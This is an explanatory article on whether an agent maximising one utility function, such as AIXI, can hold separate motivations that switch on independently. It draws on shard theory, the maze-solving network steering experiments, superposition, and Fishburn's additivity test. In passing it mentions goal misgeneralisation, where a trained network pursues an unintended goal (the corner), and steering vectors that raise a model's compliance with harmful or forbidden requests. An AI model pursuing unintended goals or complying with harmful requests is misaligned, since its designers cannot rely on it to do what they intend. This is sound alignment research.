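# Can an optimal agent with one utility function have separate motivations that switch on and off independently?

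## Background: utility maximisers, AIXI and shards

Decision theory usually describes an agent by a single standard that ranks everything that could happen, and assumes that the agent does whatever ranks highest. In everyday talk, we describe people as having several wants that come and go. For example, a person might want to eat and also to see their parents. They act on their hunger in the hour before lunch, and then it fades. A photograph on a shelf reminds them of their parents, and they pick up the phone. The question is whether an agent that always takes the best action by one standard can still have separate motivations that switch on and off independently.

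Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to give AI systems the goals their designers intend, began to dispute this question in May 2024. That month, alignment researcher Alex Turner proposed a definition of separate motivations and concluded that AIXI, the standard mathematical model of an ideal agent, has none. The dispute draws on the theory of utility maximisation, which AIXI takes to its limit, and on shard theory, an account of how learning produces values.

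### Utility and expected utility

An outcome is one complete way things could turn out, in every respect the agent cares about. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent that cannot be sure which outcome its choice will lead to has to compare gambles. The usual measure of a gamble is its expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

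Suppose the person has a free evening and can either take the train to their parents' for dinner or try a nearby restaurant alone. Dinner with the parents has utility 10, and dinner alone has utility 6. If the chosen plan fails, the person spends the evening hungry and alone, which has utility 0. The train runs with probability 0.7, and the restaurant has a free table with probability 0.9. The expected utility of the train is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and that of the restaurant is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4, so an expected utility maximiser takes the train. If the probability of the train running fell to 0.5, its expected utility would fall to 5, and the person would choose the restaurant without any change in their utility function.

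Why should anyone's preferences take this form? The classical answer is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states for a finite set of outcomes. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and it assumes four things about them:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: its preferences do not run in a circle.
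- Continuity: small changes in probability do not abruptly reverse a preference.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was.

If all four hold, there is a utility function for which the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point. Doubling every utility in the dinner example and adding 3 changes the expected utilities to 17 and 13.8, and the train's is still higher. The theorem shows that such an agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility, but it doesn't describe what happens inside the agent.

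Levine also gives a reason to expect agents to meet at least the second condition. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with, but less money. Competition may eliminate such agents over time, even if nobody designed the survivors as maximisers.

### Policies, rewards and action values

Most agents act more than once and can base later actions on what they have observed. A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history of observations. Given the agent's model of the world, each policy determines how likely each future is. A utility function over whole futures therefore gives every policy an expected utility, and the maximiser follows a policy with the highest expected utility.

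In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback, the agent has a narrower goal. At each step the environment sends it an observation and a number called the reward, and the agent tries to maximise its total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, which is called discounting. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a small example. An agent can choose action 1 or action 2 at every step, and its reward equals the number of the action, but each choice of 2 has an even chance of ending the whole interaction. The first reward is multiplied by 1/2, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8, and so on. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always choosing 2 doubles each reward, but the agent collects a reward only if the interaction has not ended at that step or earlier,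 so the expected total is 2/3.

The same example illustrates action value, written Q, which is the total reward or utility expected from taking an action now and following a given policy afterwards. Suppose the later policy is always to choose action 1. Choosing action 1 now then has an action value of 1. Choosing action 2 now gives the agent an even chance of surviving. If it survives, it gets a first reward worth 1 after discounting, plus a total of 1/2 from all the later steps, so the action value is half of 1.5, or 0.75. An agent that has the right action values needs no further foresight. It compares 1 with 0.75 and chooses action 1.

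A reward is a signal the agent receives during its life, while a utility function assigns values to outcomes, including whole histories. The discounted sum of rewards gives each history a number, so maximising it is one way of maximising a utility function, but not the only one. Wyeth and Hutter mention Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which get utility from surprising observations and need no external reward. According to Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", maximising reward is enough, because everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a received signal.

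### Idealised agents and AIXI

No real machine can calculate expected utility over whole futures except in small problems. With ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, there are 10<sup>20</sup> sequences of actions, even without counting chance outcomes. Theorists often set this obstacle aside by studying an idealised agent, defined as one that chooses the best action by its own standard, with no limit on computation. Levine considers the assumption of unbounded computation a serious drawback of the utility picture. The definition of AIXI explicitly includes this assumption.

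Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as an agent that starts out ignorant of its surroundings and does as well as possible anyway. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, describes it in words. AIXI considers every computable environment, meaning every set of rules that a computer program could use to determine which observations and rewards follow from the agent's actions. Before it has seen anything, it gives more weight to simpler environments, those that shorter programs can produce. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight. As observations come in, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes's rule, which shifts weight from environments that predicted the observations badly to those that predicted them well.

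AIXI uses the weighted mixture to plan. For each available action, it calculates the expected total reward, averaging over the environments by their current weights and assuming that it will choose later actions by the same rule. It then takes the action with the highest expected total. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes the same rule as selecting the action with the largest action value, Q. The standard needs a time limit or discounting scheme set from outside, because there is no uniquely correct way to trade early rewards against late ones.

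AIXI explores because of the same calculation that chooses all its other actions, not because of a separate drive such as curiosity. Genewein and colleagues explain that an action that reduces uncertainty already scores well when the knowledge is likely to bring more reward later, and that AIXI stops exploring once it is sure enough of its environment.

According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward when averaged over all computable environments, using the weights AIXI starts with. It does not get the highest reward in every environment, and how well it does depends heavily on those initial weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an example from Jan Leike and Hutter, the "dogmatic prior", in which the agent starts with a strong belief that any departure from some fixed course of behaviour will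 bring zero reward for ever. The agent therefore never departs from that course and never learns whether the belief is true, so it can do badly in its actual environment while still being optimal on average under its initial weights. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* thus goes too far in crediting the theory with showing that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in any environment to which it gives some initial weight.

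AIXI is also incomputable, meaning that no program can carry out its calculation exactly, however long it runs. Some algorithms approximate it more closely with more computation, though Genewein and colleagues call them impractical. People use AIXI as a theoretical benchmark for real or proposed agents, including in the dispute about motivations.

Standard AIXI maximises reward that comes from outside. Wyeth and Hutter point out that it therefore does not model every agent that decision theory allows, and their paper extends it to a much wider class of utility functions over histories. The one utility function that AIXI maximises is expected total reward in the standard case, but it can be something else in the extended case.

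### Shard theory

In *Shard Theory*, a series of posts that began on the AI Alignment Forum in July 2022, Pope, Turner and colleagues asked how learning leads a brain or a trained network to want anything. One post, "Reward is not the optimization target", argues that a system trained with rewards need not end up seeking reward, because the rewards strengthen certain habits of thought, which then steer the system. Levine agrees that trained agents often fail to adopt reward as their goal, especially once conditions differ from those of training.

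*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, states the theory's central claim that human values are influences on decisions, formed by past reinforcement and activated by particular contexts. In its example, a person sees a friend smile, and the brain's reward centre responds. A process called credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet or tell a joke. The result is a shard, a computation that becomes active in situations like those of past reinforcement and then influences decisions. In this case, it favours decisions like the ones that led to the smile.

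Quintin Pope and Turner's best-known example is a baby with a pouch of apple juice. They assume that most of the brain's fine wiring starts out random and that the brain learns both by predicting what comes next and by reinforcement. They also suppose, for the sake of the story, that the genes supply one simple circuit that gives a reward when a hungry baby tastes sugar. When the baby happens to pick up the pouch and sip, the reward strengthens whatever computations came just before, and the baby becomes more likely to reach for juice when a pouch is in view.

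At this stage the baby has only a reflex. Later it acquires a rough model of the room and can represent juice that is out of sight behind it. If the baby then turns round, grabs the pouch and drinks, the reward strengthens the turning as well as the grabbing. After many such episodes the baby has a set of computations that steer it towards juice, which Pope and Turner call a juice-shard. The shard is about juice as represented in the baby's model of the world. Although the sugar circuit produced the shard, the shard need not refer to the circuit or to reward.

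A baby with several shards still has to do one thing at a time. Pope and Turner describe the process as bidding, in which an active shard pushes for plans that lead to its object and a planner settles on a coherent course of action. Lawrence Chan explains what a bid is in a critical summary of the theory, published as LawrenceC in December 2022. The juice-shard might bring a memory of drinking juice to the baby's attention, because this has previously led the planner to produce plans that end in juice. It does not vote on muscle movements, and it has no special tendency to influence the planner in ways that have never come up before.

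As Chan reads it, the theory does not specify how the planner works, how much weight each shard has or how the bids combine. He offers a toy version of his own in which each shard outputs a score, and the agent follows a given shard with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. If two shards scored 2 and 0, the agent would follow the first about 88 per cent of the time. If their scores were equal, it would follow each half the time. He also notes that there was no precise definition of a shard, and no procedure for identifying an agent's shards from a description of the agent.

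### Chan's comparison of agent models

Chan compares shard theory with other models of agents that learn by reinforcement. In the rational-agent model, the whole agent maximises one utility function, which people often assume matches the reward it received in training. In subagent models, the agent is a collection of smaller agents, each maximising its own utility function. He also discusses Steven Byrnes's model of the brain, in which a small, largely innate steering system guides a large system that learns from scratch.

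On his account, shards differ from subagents in two respects. First, they need not be rational; a shard may be inert most of the time and active in only a few situations. Second, by default they do no planning or search of their own, since they carry out strategies that reinforcement has already taught. In the food-and-parents case, a subagent for seeing the parents would constantly search for ways to arrange a visit. A shard for the parents could be just a tendency to think of their faces at the sight of a suitcase, and then to favour plans that include a train journey.

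The boundary between shards and subagents is not sharp. A reader who had written earlier essays on subagents replied that the subagents he described could also be inactive most of the time, and that some of them merely carried out habits. Chan accepted that the two accounts had much in common, though he thought "agent" was an odd word for a habit. Shards also vary. Some are close to reflexes, while others, in Chan's summary, pursue a goal strategically in all contexts and may gradually take control. His example is a shard for being healthy that steers a person away from a sweet shop, so the shard for sweets never activates.

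Overall, Chan considers shard theory broader than its rivals because it allows an agent to have parts that are not rational, but narrower because it requires every value to come from past reinforcement. Only the first difference is relevant to AIXI, because AIXI's motivations are defined by a formula and did not come from past reinforcement.

### One standard against several influences

The apparent conflict with utility maximisation comes from the words "contextually activated". Pope and Turner contrast a utility function, which grades options and stays the same across contexts, with values, which in their sense bid for and against options and vary with the context. Their example is a shopper who stays out of the sweets aisle to avoid temptation. Someone who maximised a fixed function of sweets, leisure and health would have no reason to stay out, because they could walk down the aisle and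 buy nothing. The detour makes sense for someone who expects the sight of the sweets to activate a currently inactive motivation that their other motivations favour keeping inactive.

If the person with the photograph on the shelf is a utility maximiser, they assign a fixed utility to an evening with their parents. The photograph can then affect their choice only by changing what they believe or what they can do, as a cancelled train would. A person made up of shards may have no motivation to see their parents until they notice the photograph. AIXI seems to be an extreme case of a utility maximiser. It applies the same test of expected total reward after every possible history, and no part of that test appears to apply only in certain situations.

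## Turner's definition of separate motivations, and why he says AIXI has none

### The definition and its four cases

On 1 May 2024, in a short post on the forum LessWrong, Turner proposed the kind of definition that Chan had found missing from shard theory. Under this definition, a policy has shards if it implements at least two "motivational circuits" that can activate independently. Turner made the independence condition more precise by requiring a compositional representation of the contexts in which the circuits activate, meaning one that encodes several factors so that each can vary while the others stay fixed.

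A person who wants to eat and to see their parents can have each wish on or off, which gives four combinations. If the wishes are independent in Turner's sense, the person can be in any of the four states, and switching one wish on or off doesn't change the other. The wishes may still tend to occur together. Someone who usually misses their parents at dinner time meets the condition as long as they can also have either wish without the other.

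Under Pope and Turner's original definition, an agent that had never learned from reinforcement had no shards, however it worked internally. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) excluded AIXI on similar grounds, arguing that an AIXI-like planner optimises directly and so would not form shards unless it learned a goal other than the intended one. The 2024 definition does not mention past reinforcement, so Turner needed another reason to exclude AIXI.

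He applied the definition to four cases. Humans meet it, because a person can want food and want to see their parents at the same time, and both wishes can affect their plans. A neural network that solves mazes also meets it, because Turner and his colleagues had found two directions in its internal activity, one connected with a piece of cheese and the other with the top-right corner of the maze. AIXI does not meet it, because it only maximises one utility function. The last case is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for actions that score well by an internal objective. A mesa-optimiser with a single objective does not meet the definition either, because it has no second motivation that could switch on and off separately.

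The mesa-optimiser and the maze network both come from training, but Turner reaches opposite conclusions about whether they have shards because they work differently inside. He concluded that whether a system has shards depends on its implementation, not its behaviour. Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, disputed this.

### The argument about AIXI

Turner's reasoning about AIXI is brief and leaves one step unstated. Written out in full, it runs as follows:

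1. An agent has shards only if it has at least two motivational circuits that can activate independently.
2. AIXI maximises one utility function.
3. An agent that maximises one utility function has only one motivational circuit.
4. Therefore, AIXI has no shards.

The conclusion follows from two premises. The first is part of Turner's definition, and the second is true of AIXI by construction, even in the versions that Wyeth and Hutter extended to other utility functions.

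The third premise, which Turner left unstated, is the weak one. It is that the number of mechanisms inside an agent can be inferred from the number of standards by which the agent chooses. A company may judge every decision by its effect on yearly profit, a single number, while one department handles sales and another handles costs, each busy at different times of the year. Nobody could work out how many departments the company has from the fact that it maximises profit. Daniel Kokotajlo and a commenter called cubefox both objected to this step in Turner's argument, because a utility function can itself be a sum of parts. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't support the premise either, because it doesn't specify what happens inside the agent.

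Turner could defend the premise by counting only the source of the standard as a motivation. On that view, the company's departments supply estimates, and the profit goal supplies all the motivation. AIXI would likewise have one motivation, however many calculations go into its choices. But the premise would then be true only because of how he used the word "motivational", which his post does not define.

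### The maze-solving network

Turner supported only one of his four cases, the maze network, with experiments on the system's internals. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports these experiments, which were part of a project Turner supervised. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had already trained the network, along with fourteen others, to study goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

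At each step, the network receives a picture of a maze and either moves one square or stays where it is. During training, a piece of cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Reaching it earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. A network that sought cheese and a network that sought the top-right corner would have earned almost the same rewards, so training barely favoured one goal over the other.

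Mini and colleagues then tested the network on mazes with the cheese in other places. They analysed 5,239 mazes with a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. In others it headed for the corner instead, and in some it reached neither.

The network was less likely to go to the cheese when any of three distances was larger: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those two squares. A statistical model based on these distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 per cent of mazes, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that the network would reach the cheese. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues different goals in different contexts.

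The researchers were particularly interested in the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which helped predict the outcome even after they controlled for the number of steps. An agent that discounts later rewards should care only about the steps, because it cannot walk through walls. They suggested that seeing nearby cheese activates cheese-seeking, much as the photograph on the shelf activates the wish to phone one's parents. However, they were more cautious about this factor than about the number of steps. When they repeated the analysis on thirteen networks trained with different corner sizes, the finding did not hold up in four of them, where the distance had no weight in three and a slightly positive weight in the other.

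We would also expect context-dependent behaviour from some agents with a single utility function. Suppose an agent assigns fixed values to reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, and discounts both by the number of steps. It will go to the cheese when it is close and to the corner when the cheese is far. The case for separate motivations therefore depends on what the researchers found inside the network.

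The network has a layer with 128 channels about halfway through. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, called activations, and positions on the grid correspond roughly to positions in the maze. By looking at the grids, Mini and colleagues identified eleven channels with high activations at the location of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the decision square in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the network's choices largely through the information they carry about the cheese's location.

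A second measure gave a less clear result. Across all the open squares of 30 mazes, replacing the eleven channels changed the probabilities of the network's moves by an average of 1.26 per cent when the cheese was in a random place and 0.88 per cent when it was in the same place. Replacing eleven randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. Mini and colleagues acknowledged that the difference was smaller than they would expect if the channels responded only to the cheese.

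They could also redirect the network by changing just one of the layer's 32,768 activations. When they set one in a cheese channel to a large positive value, the network often walked to the matching part of the maze, as if the cheese were there. This worked less well for targets far from the usual route to the corner. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than editing all eleven channels, which suggests that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits they did not find.

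### What the cheese and corner directions do

The two directions Turner cited come from a different kind of edit. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a layer's activations while a network is running. They usually obtain it by recording the activations in two contrasting situations and subtracting one set from the other. For their "cheese vector", Mini and colleagues took the activations at the start of a maze with cheese and subtracted the activations for the same maze without cheese. For their "top-right vector", they compared a maze with a modified version in which the network could reach a point further into the top-right corner. The paper's main text and appendix describe this second subtraction in opposite orders. The appendix subtracts the original maze's activations from the modified maze's, which fits better with the researchers' observation that a path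 to the extreme corner attracts the network there.

They tested each vector on 100 mazes and illustrated the combined edit with an example.

| Edit | Effect on the network |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to head for the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No change in how often it heads for the cheese |
| Add the top-right vector | More likely to head for the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | No less likely to head for the corner |
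| Subtract the cheese vector and add the top-right vector | Ignores the cheese and is drawn to the corner |

The combined edit is the best evidence that the two motivations are independent, because neither change cancelled the other. The researchers had expected the vectors to interfere. They claimed only that the vectors "sometimes" do not, and they did not measure how often.

Under Turner's definition, each motivation must be able to vary while the other stays fixed. The study's edits could switch off cheese-seeking and strengthen corner-seeking, but none switched off corner-seeking. The study therefore does not show that the network can seek cheese without also seeking the corner. Turner's 2024 post mentions two motivational circuits, but the study's abstract claims only that circuits were found for one of the network's goals.

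It is also unclear whether subtracting the cheese vector removes a motivation. In many mazes, the edit had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, although in a few it did not. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Mini and colleagues concluded that the edit probably removes the network's ability to see cheese at a particular location. An agent with a fixed utility function that values both cheese and the corner would also stop heading for cheese it could no longer see, even though it valued cheese as much as before.

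The top-right vector is a better candidate for a motivation. The researchers hypothesize that the network represents how much to prioritize reaching the corner, and that adding the vector raises this priority. Their experiments do not rule out that the vector instead changes what the network perceives about the maze.

### How cleanly steering directions separate

The maze study examined a small network in 2023. Researchers have since studied steering vectors mainly in language models, usually to control traits such as tone, honesty or willingness to refuse a request. These traits are not quite motivations, but the studies show how well we can expect a direction in a network's activations to isolate a single influence on its behaviour.

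A trait does not always correspond to a single direction. Braun (2025) tested steering on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Each steering vector was averaged over many pairs of contrasting examples. Steering was more reliable when the differences within pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the vector clearly separated examples that showed the behaviour from those that did not. Braun suggests that steering fails when no straight line can approximate how the model represents a behaviour. He also found that different prompt styles produced vectors that pointed in different directions for the same behaviour but worked about equally well, so finding a direction that controls a behaviour is not enough to show that the model itself uses that direction.

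A direction can also combine several traits. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, cite earlier studies in which a "happiness" vector made a model more willing to comply with harmful requests, and a vector for awareness of gender bias made age bias worse. They tried to split such vectors into their components with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each input from a few directions out of a larger set. They trained it on differences between pairs of activations rather than on single activations, because steering vectors are made from such differences. In one test, they split up a vector made by contrasting unsafe and safe answers. Some of its components related to refusing requests, and removing them from the vector changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. The components were more specific than the original vector,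 but the researchers relied on other language models to interpret them and choose which to keep.

Even if each vector represents only one trait, two vectors can interfere. Researchers often measure the overlap between two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a similarity of −0.45 between the vectors for concise and expert tones in one layer of a model, and 0.46 between those for casual and empathetic tones. Adding the first pair partly cancels both effects, and adding the second pair can exaggerate them. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), the vectors for output language, conciseness and compliance with forbidden requests were nearly at right angles to each other. Adding all three steered the models more successfully than written instructions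 did.

The combined edit in the maze study is not just a chance result, since some pairs of directions in language models also combine well. Because other pairs do not, researchers have to test each pair before calling it independent.

### The missing definition of a motivational circuit

Turner acknowledged that his definition left "motivational circuit" undefined, and that a strict reading of "compositional" would require different shards to have directions at right angles.

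Turner explained that "motivational circuit" is hard to define because the obvious definitions seem to include every neural network whose output is not constant. If a circuit is motivational whenever its activity affects what the agent does, then the part of the maze network that detects walls counts, because the network's moves depend on where the walls are. Most people would call this perception. Under such a broad definition, a system could easily have two motivational circuits, and the maze network would have them even if cheese were its only goal.

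A stricter definition might require each circuit to represent a goal and search for ways to reach it. That would exclude wall detection, but also many shards in the original theory, such as the baby's early reflex of reaching for a pouch of juice, since Chan described shards as doing no planning or search of their own by default. An intermediate definition might count anything that makes the agent favour certain outcomes, rather than informing it about the world. This would fit the food-and-parents example, but researchers would need a way to tell these two roles apart inside a network, and the cheese vector shows how hard that can be.

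The same gap affects the argument about AIXI. One utility function means one motivational circuit if a circuit is whatever supplies the agent's final standard, but if any internal computation that pushes towards an outcome counts, we can't tell whether AIXI has only one without knowing how it calculates its action values.

### Orthogonal directions and a weaker condition

Turner's other problem arises when one tries to apply the idea of a compositional representation to a neural network. Suppose each shard has its own direction in a layer's activations, and the amount of activity along that direction represents how active the shard is. Let **u** and **v** be the directions of a food shard and a parents shard, each of length 1. If the food shard has strength *a* and the parents shard has strength *b*, the layer's activations are *a***u** + *b***v**. One way to read the strength of the food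 shard is to take the inner product of the activations with **u**, which gives

*a* + *b*(**u** · **v**).

The second term is interference from the parents shard. It is zero for every value of *b* only if **u** · **v** = 0, meaning the directions are orthogonal (at right angles). A layer with *d* neurons can have at most *d* mutually orthogonal directions, so it could hold at most *d* shards. Turner considered this limit unrealistic because networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

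Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that features can be read separately even if the directions that represent them are not orthogonal. In their example, a layer with two neurons represents "cat" by the direction (1/2, √3/2) and "happy" by (1, 0), which are 60 degrees apart. The next layer can still read each feature exactly by using different directions, (0, 2/√3) for "cat" and (1, −1/√3) for "happy". If "cat" has strength 2 and "happy" has strength 3, the activations are (4, √3). Their inner product with the reading direction for "cat" is 2, and with the one for "happy" it is 4 − 1 = 3. Each reading is exact because the direction for reading one feature is orthogonal to the direction that represents the other.

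Turner's claim that compositional directions must be orthogonal is therefore too strong, but his limit on their number still holds. Every shard can be read exactly in every possible combination only if no shard's direction is a weighted sum of the others. A space with *d* dimensions can contain at most *d* such directions, whether or not they are orthogonal.

Exceeding the limit requires accepting small errors or restricting the combinations. A commenter, samshap, suggested replacing orthogonality with the restricted isometry property, a condition from the mathematics of recovering signals from few measurements. Roughly, each pair of shard directions may overlap by less than a small number ε. According to samshap, a network could then have many more shards than dimensions and still allow full recovery of their activity, provided that only a few are active at a time.

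The restricted isometry property concerns whole combinations of shards. Let **x** be the list of shard strengths, and let *A* be the matrix that turns this list into the layer's activations. *Sparsity and ℓp-Restricted Isometry* (Guruswami, Manohar and Mosheiff, 2022) defines *A* as having the property if the length of *A***x** is roughly proportional to the length of **x** whenever **x** has at most *k* non-zero entries. Two different lists with at most *k*/2 active shards each must then produce different activations. If they produced the same activations, *A* would turn their difference, a non-zero list with at most *k* non-zero entries, into a vector of length zero, which the property rules out. TU Berlin's *The Restricted Isometry Property* adds that recovering **x** from the activations remains stable when there is noise, and that suitable random matrices have the property with very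 high probability.

Capping the overlap between every pair of directions guarantees the property when few shards are active. If every direction has length 1 and no overlap exceeds ε in size, the squared length of a combination of *k* shards differs from the sum of their squared strengths by at most a fraction (*k* − 1)ε. With a cap of 0.05, the difference is at most 20 per cent for five active shards. For 21, the bound reaches 100 per cent and no longer guarantees the property.

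Recovering the strengths in this way may take a complicated calculation, but a later layer of a network can most easily use what a single inner product can recover. Garg and colleagues calculated how many neurons this simpler method requires if small errors are acceptable. For *m* features with at most *k* active at once, a number proportional to *k*² log *m* is enough, and they proved that the true requirement is not far below this. Squaring the number of features doubles this figure, while doubling the number active at once quadruples it. With more complicated methods, the requirement grows roughly in proportion to *k* instead of *k*².

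Samshap's condition therefore avoids the limit that dimensions place on the number of shards, but it also weakens the definition. Strict compositionality allows shards to be active in any combination, while under the weaker condition the network can keep them apart only when few are active. This matters little for someone who wants food and also wants to see their parents, but it could matter for an agent with hundreds of wishes active at once. The limit on dimensions doesn't affect Turner's verdict on the maze network, because his definition requires only two independent circuits.

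Separate directions do not guarantee separate motivations. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) points out that orthogonality guarantees only that activity along one direction does not affect an inner-product reading of the other. A later layer could still combine the two readings so that hunger suppresses the wish to see one's parents.

Training can make directions more nearly orthogonal, although it does not seem to do so by default. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to represent the activity in a middle layer of a two-billion-parameter language model. Its directions overlapped most without a penalty for overlap, and stronger penalties made them more nearly orthogonal. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems did not fall significantly. In one problem about a man called Mike, the researchers replaced the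 feature for his name with a feature for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still reached the correct answer of 624. They also derived an upper limit on the side effects of such an edit, which is lower when the average squared overlap between features is smaller. This work is closer to what Turner's definition requires than reading two features separately, because it concerns changing one feature while leaving the effects of the other alone.

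These conditions all apply to systems that represent their states as lists of activations. AIXI is a formula with no layers or neurons, so it has no shard directions to test for overlap. Turner's claim that AIXI has no separate motivations therefore depends on the informal half of his definition, which requires two motivational circuits.

### Drori's proposal to look for shards in training updates

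Jacob Drori suggested a different way to define shards precisely, in a set of short research notes that includes *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*. He started from Pope and Turner's 2022 definition, in which a shard consists of contextually activated computations that result from similar past reinforcement events. To make this definition programmable, he needed to specify what counts as a computation and when two reinforcement events are similar.

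He took the computations to be directions in the space of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Several research groups have developed methods for breaking a network down into such directions. He replaced the reinforcement events with the parameter updates that reinforcement learning makes. Two updates are similar if they belong to the same cluster, and one update can belong to several clusters. Drori proposed finding the clusters by training a sparse autoencoder on the updates. The autoencoder would learn to rebuild each update from a few directions, and each direction it learned would be a shard.

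In the example of the baby and the juice, the method would record every change that reinforcement made to the brain's wiring. If many of those changes shared a component that strengthened reaching for juice, the autoencoder might find that component, which would be the juice-shard. This is only an illustration, since Drori limited his proposal to neural networks.

Drori identified three practical obstacles. First, a network has far more parameters than a single layer has activations, so storing enough updates would take a lot of memory. Researchers could reduce this problem by studying only some of the parameters, or by training the autoencoder alongside the network and keeping only the latest updates. Second, the autoencoder would itself need a huge number of parameters, though a more compact form of autoencoder could help. Third, there might be no way to rebuild each update from a small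 number of directions. Here Drori took hope from a 2025 study by Mukherjee and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a language model's parameters. He did not run the experiment, however, and he described his definitions as somewhat arbitrary.

The proposal replaces the undefined "motivational circuit" with something researchers could measure, but a direction found this way might not be a motivation. Reinforcement can improve a model's arithmetic or teach it to format its answers, and the autoencoder would find those changes too. The proposal also would not test whether two shards can activate independently, which is the central requirement of Turner's 2024 definition.

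AIXI has no shards under Drori's definition, because it has no parameters for reinforcement to update. An agent that maximised the same utility function could have shards if reinforcement learning had produced it. Turner's argument depends on the number of utility functions, but that number makes no difference under Drori's definition.

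## When one utility function divides into parts

Cubefox objected to Turner's unstated premise by asking how an agent with two shards, one for each of two goods, differs from an agent with a single utility function that gives a value to every combination of those goods. Kokotajlo also objected to the premise, pointing out that people usually imagine a utility function as a sum, for example 10 for ice cream plus 5 for cookies.

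With Kokotajlo's numbers, an agent assigns 0 to having neither dessert, 5 to a cookie alone, 10 to ice cream alone and 15 to both. We can write this utility function as a list of four values or as a sum of two terms, one for each dessert, and the agent makes the same choices either way. If a second dessert adds little once the agent has had one, however, it might value both at only 11. The agent still has a single utility function, but adding 10 for ice cream and 5 for a cookie no longer gives the value of having both. Only some utility functions divide into a part for each good, and utility theorists worked out which ones do long before anyone wrote about shards.

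### A test with two gambles

An additive utility function is a sum of terms, each depending on one aspect of the outcome. If the aspects have levels *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub>, it has the form

*u*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub>) = *u*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *u*<sub>n</sub>(*x*<sub>n</sub>).

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn proposed a test for this property in his 1965 paper *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*. He observed that most procedures for rating people or products on several criteria depend on additivity, often implicitly, and that nobody had satisfactorily defined it in terms of gambles. He developed the theory more fully in *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970).

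For two goods, such as ice cream and a cookie, the test compares two gambles. One gives an even chance of both goods or neither, and the other gives an even chance of only the ice cream or only the cookie. The agent has a 50 per cent chance of getting each good in either gamble, so the gambles differ only in whether the goods arrive together.

| Gamble | Expected utility if both are worth 15 | Expected utility if both are worth 11 |
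|---|---|---|
| Even chance of both or neither | (15 + 0)/2 = 7.5 | (11 + 0)/2 = 5.5 |
| Even chance of ice cream alone or a cookie alone | (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 | (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 |

An agent with an additive utility function must be indifferent, because each term depends only on the chance of its own good. The converse also holds here. Indifference means that *u*(both) + *u*(neither) = *u*(ice cream) + *u*(cookie), which we can rearrange as

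*u*(both) − *u*(cookie) = *u*(ice cream) − *u*(neither).

Ice cream therefore adds the same amount whether or not the agent has a cookie, and that amount can serve as the ice cream term. When the two together are worth 11, ice cream adds 10 without a cookie but only 6 with one, so no pair of separate cookie and ice cream terms can add up to the agent's utility.

Fishburn proved that even-chance gambles are enough to test whether a utility function is additive across any number of aspects, provided that the agent maximises expected utility and every combination of levels is possible. The function is additive if the agent is always indifferent between two such gambles when each aspect, taken separately, has the same probabilities in both. In the proof, he finds the terms by starting from a baseline outcome, changing one aspect at a time, and recording how much utility each change adds.

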